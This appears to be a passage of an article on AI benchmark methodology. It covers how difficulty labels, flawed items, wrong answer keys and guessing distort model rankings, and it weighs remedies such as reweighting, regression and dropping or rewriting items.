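1. A program picks the four available items closest to the target difficulty.
2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them four times. Its prompt gives the target difficulty and shows other items with their difficulties.
3. GPT-5.4 checks the answers to the new items.
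4. The panel of 12 models attempts the items that pass, which places them on the benchmark's existing scale.
5. The new items join the pool for the next round.

The search stops after eight rounds, or earlier if an item is close enough to the target. At least three people then check the best item.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%. Rewriting randomly chosen items the same number of times, without feedback, reduced it by 18%.

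The researchers also fine-tuned three models to improve near a gap in the AIME of 2024, 2025 or 2026. None of the gains was statistically detectable on the original 30 items, but all three became detectable after BenchFill added one item. The published averages imply that accuracy rose by 72, 84 and 100 points on the added item and by about 1 point or less on the original items. With only one added item, it's impossible to tell whether the models improved at problems of that difficulty or only at that problem.

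### Does a harder rewrite need more reasoning?

BenchFill's prompt specifies how hard the new item should be but not what should make it hard. GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers check that the answer is correct. The paper doesn't describe comparing the new item's steps or wording with the original's, so an item could reach its target difficulty because its grammar is worse.

The published examples don't show this happening. One problem puts 6 black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard. Its rewrite puts 7 on a 9 × 9 board, and the estimated difficulty rises from 0.864 to 0.886. Another problem asks how many regions a disk has after 25 random cuts and two diameters. Its rewrite has 8 cuts and one diameter, which leaves fewer cases to consider. The estimated difficulty falls from 0.750 to 0.674. The language is about equally plain before and after.

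But a rewrite can also change an item's difficulty without changing the reasoning or the wording. A third example mainly changes a constant in a formula from 3 to 1, and the solution takes the same steps. Models that had memorised the original answer could still do worse on the new version. Three chosen examples are also weak evidence about the other rewrites.

If a difficulty label is meant to track reasoning depth, the benchmark's builder could keep only the harder rewrites that need a longer chain of dependent steps than the original question but have similar wording.

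### Badly written items can change a ranking

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and his colleagues used a language model to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules from education. For example, a question must have one best answer, and the wrong options must be plausible. The researchers counted an item as flawed if it broke at least two rules. Ten models averaged 75% on the flawed items and 83% on the others.

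Removing the flawed items changed the order of the top six models. The last column gives averages over random samples of the same size.

| Model | All items | Without flawed items | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) | 91.6% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) | 90.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) | 90.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) | 89.9% (4th) |
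| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5th) | 91.9% (6th) | 87.2% (5th) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6th) | 92.7% (5th) | 86.8% (6th) |

The other four models kept their ranks. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.927 after removing the flawed items and 0.986 for the random samples. Removing items that had appeared online, or items that models could answer by exploiting shortcuts in the options, didn't change the order.

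GPT-5 lost first place by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell more clearly, from 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5 Mini in the random samples to 1.6 points behind.

The mix of items also matters. The judge flagged about 83% of all items, including every item in one benchmark, so most of the remaining items came from two benchmarks, ARC and MMLU. The random samples' average score is close to what this new mix would produce, which suggests that they had the same mix. If so, changing the mix was enough to make Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, and the flaws account for the other changes.

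The judge is a weaker point, because even the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of only 0.53 with human annotators on the benchmark items. The researchers say they used the judges that agreed best with people, so Gemini may have flagged the items. If it did, the model that rose to first place also determined which items to remove, and it may tend to flag items that confuse it.

### From falling accuracy to weak reasoning

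Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark's easy items and 60% on its hard ones, and a reader concludes that the model is weak at deep reasoning. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

1. The fall is too large to be chance, and guessing doesn't distort it.
2. The answers marked wrong really are wrong.
3. The hard items need longer chains of dependent steps.
4. The tiers don't differ in anything else that makes the model fail.
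5. A good reasoner's accuracy would fall less.
6. The result would hold for other tasks that need deep reasoning.

What the labels track determines which premise is most likely to fail:

| What "hard" tracks | Premise that fails | Evidence that would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The tiers don't differ in anything else | Matched plain and convoluted versions in every tier |
| Knowledge | The tiers don't differ in anything else | A separate test of the facts, or the same items with the facts supplied |
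| Models' failures | The hard items need longer chains | An analysis of the steps by people who haven't seen the results |
| Faulty keys or grading | The answers marked wrong really are wrong | Expert review of the questions, keys and marking |

**Knowledge.** If the model knows the necessary facts for only two-thirds of the hard items and reasons equally well in both tiers, it will score 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% on the hard ones, which would explain the whole fall. Bean and colleagues recommend testing required knowledge directly and adjusting the scores, so that a model doesn't lose marks for missing facts when the test is meant to measure something else.

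Wrong answer keys on a third of the hard items would also lower a score of 90% to about 60%. An error rate that high is plausible. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that about 41% of the labels were wrong in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark whose builders selected pictures that a model had gotten wrong.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. For four of them, they reviewed only questions where graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Across all six, they attributed 194 of 308 errors to the question or the answer key, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model.

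Correcting such errors can shrink an apparent gap in difficulty. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 83% on UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, and 47% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. After the audit it scored 92% and 79%, so the gap fell from 36 points to 13. The comparison is rough because the audit removed many questions and the model could use tools only on the Humanity's Last Exam questions.

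Even a real mistake may come from a question's wording and have little to do with deep reasoning. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics question that asks for the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead. Rewording the final request would help show whether the phrasing caused the mistake.

Some benchmarks sort items into difficulty tiers by how often models fail them. New models' results can confirm the order of these tiers, as they did for CARTE, but only an analysis of the steps involved in solving the items can show that the hard ones need more reasoning.

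Guessing can also distort comparisons of how steeply different models' accuracy falls as questions get harder. On questions with four options, a weak model might drop only from 30% to 27%, because guessing alone gives about 25%, while a strong one drops from 90% to 70%. On MMLU's science and mathematics items, Paquin and Jain found that more capable models' accuracy appeared to fall more steeply as a text-based measure of reasoning depth rose, with a correlation of −0.77. But simulated models with no underlying difference of this kind gave a correlation of −0.90, and only a small difference remained after Paquin and Jain allowed for guessing.

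A solver's accuracy can fall on longer problems even if it is no worse at any single step. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete 92% of four-step problems but only 67% of twenty-step ones. The same drop occurs when the twenty steps don't depend on each other, so a benchmark builder who wants to test depth should compare chains of dependent steps with the same number and kind of independent steps.

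One benchmark is not enough to show that a result applies to deep reasoning in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a standard test from psychology, in which scores on two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history trivia. If all the correlations are equally high, the benchmarks may only measure how good a model is overall. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds that using a word like "reasoning" requires a theory of how that ability relates to others, so that results can support or contradict the theory.

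### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report each tier separately | A total that depends on the mix | Small tiers give uncertain scores |
| Reweight the items | A mix that doesn't match the intended use | Errors in heavily weighted items count for more |
| Adjust for wording by regression | Tiers that differ in measured features of wording | Unmeasured features stay in, and some measures also track reasoning |
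| Drop items | Faulty items, or too many of one difficulty | Fewer items and a different mix |
| Rewrite items | Faulty or badly worded items | Expert time, new errors and a break with old scores |

Reporting scores by difficulty tier is the easiest remedy. It would show that model A is better on easy items and model B on hard ones. But with 100 hard items, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Model rankings can also change by chance on small subsets. Paquin and Jain found that 22% of the top 50 models on the full MMLU were not in the top 50 on its science and mathematics items. When they used random sets of the same number of items, 14% of the top 50 dropped out, and with random groups of whole subjects, about 22% did, so the result needn't reflect a special difference between reasoning and recall. Tier scores therefore need margins of error, but only 16% of the benchmarks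 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Reweighting is best when the evaluator knows the intended mix, but it adds no information about the hard items. If the mostly easy benchmark has 500 items, model A's score of 84% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Reweighting the same answers to an even split raises the margin to 4.9 points, because half the score now depends on the 100 hard items. If the two models' errors are independent, B's 4-point lead would be well within the margin of error for the difference between their scores.

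Some methods derive the weights from the models' own results. One formula in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) weights each item by 1 divided by its pass rate. If every item in a tier has the tier's average pass rate, this weighting puts model B ahead of A on the mostly easy benchmark, by 77.3% to 77.1%. But an item that only 2% of attempts pass, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, would count about 46 times as much as a typical easy item.

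Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, use a more elaborate version. A model earns credit for solving difficult questions, and a question counts as more difficult when competent models fail it. A program updates the model scores and the difficulty scores until they stop changing. For 30 models and 35,550 questions, the resulting ranking mostly matched the ranking by plain accuracy, with some surprising exceptions. The tiny model Qwen2-0.5B, with 20.2% accuracy, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses could easily explain both hard-question figures. A model that happens to match an incorrect answer key would also earn extra credit.

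Regression estimates the effect of reasoning depth while holding measured wording constant. In the earlier example, it could split the 22-point gap into 10 points for depth and 12 for wording only because both tiers contained plain and convoluted items. If every hard item were convoluted and every easy one plain, regression could not separate the two effects. Adjusting for the number of noun phrases would remove part of the effect of reasoning, because items with more steps tend to have more noun phrases. On MMLU, length and readability together explained less than 1% of the variation in difficulty, so adjusting for them would change very little.

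A regression can also look more precise than it is when items resemble each other, as MMLU items on the same subject do. Paquin and Jain tested whether nine text features had different effects in science and mathematics than in other subjects. When they treated every item as independent, five differences looked significant, but only one remained significant under their strictest adjustment for similarity within subjects.

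Dropping items can improve a benchmark's mix of difficulties. BenchFill removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the mix more uniform, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. The average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while dropping items at random gave 0.895. Minerva-Math accounted for about 60% of the gain. Agreement with other benchmarks is also a limited test, because they may share the same flaws.

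Dropping faulty items makes scores before and after hard to compare. The audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam left 116 of 202. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 advanced physics problems in CMT-Benchmark, 29 of them after repairs, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. Repairing problems allows a cleaner comparison, but it took specialists in each subfield, and adding a missing assumption can make a problem easier as well as clearer.

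Repairs to a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model to make MMLU's questions harder. According to the judge in *BenchMarker*, the share of questions with a correct answer among the supposedly wrong options rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an atomic number changes. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

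Correcting an item in one benchmark also doesn't correct copies of it in others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that had reused their items, sometimes in many generated variants.

Benchmark builders should correct answer keys and grading before they reweight any items, because giving hard items more weight also gives more weight to any errors in them. They can then check the difficulty labels against each item's reasoning steps and wording, and publish every model's result on every item, so that anyone who needs a different mix of difficulties can calculate the score for it without rerunning the models.
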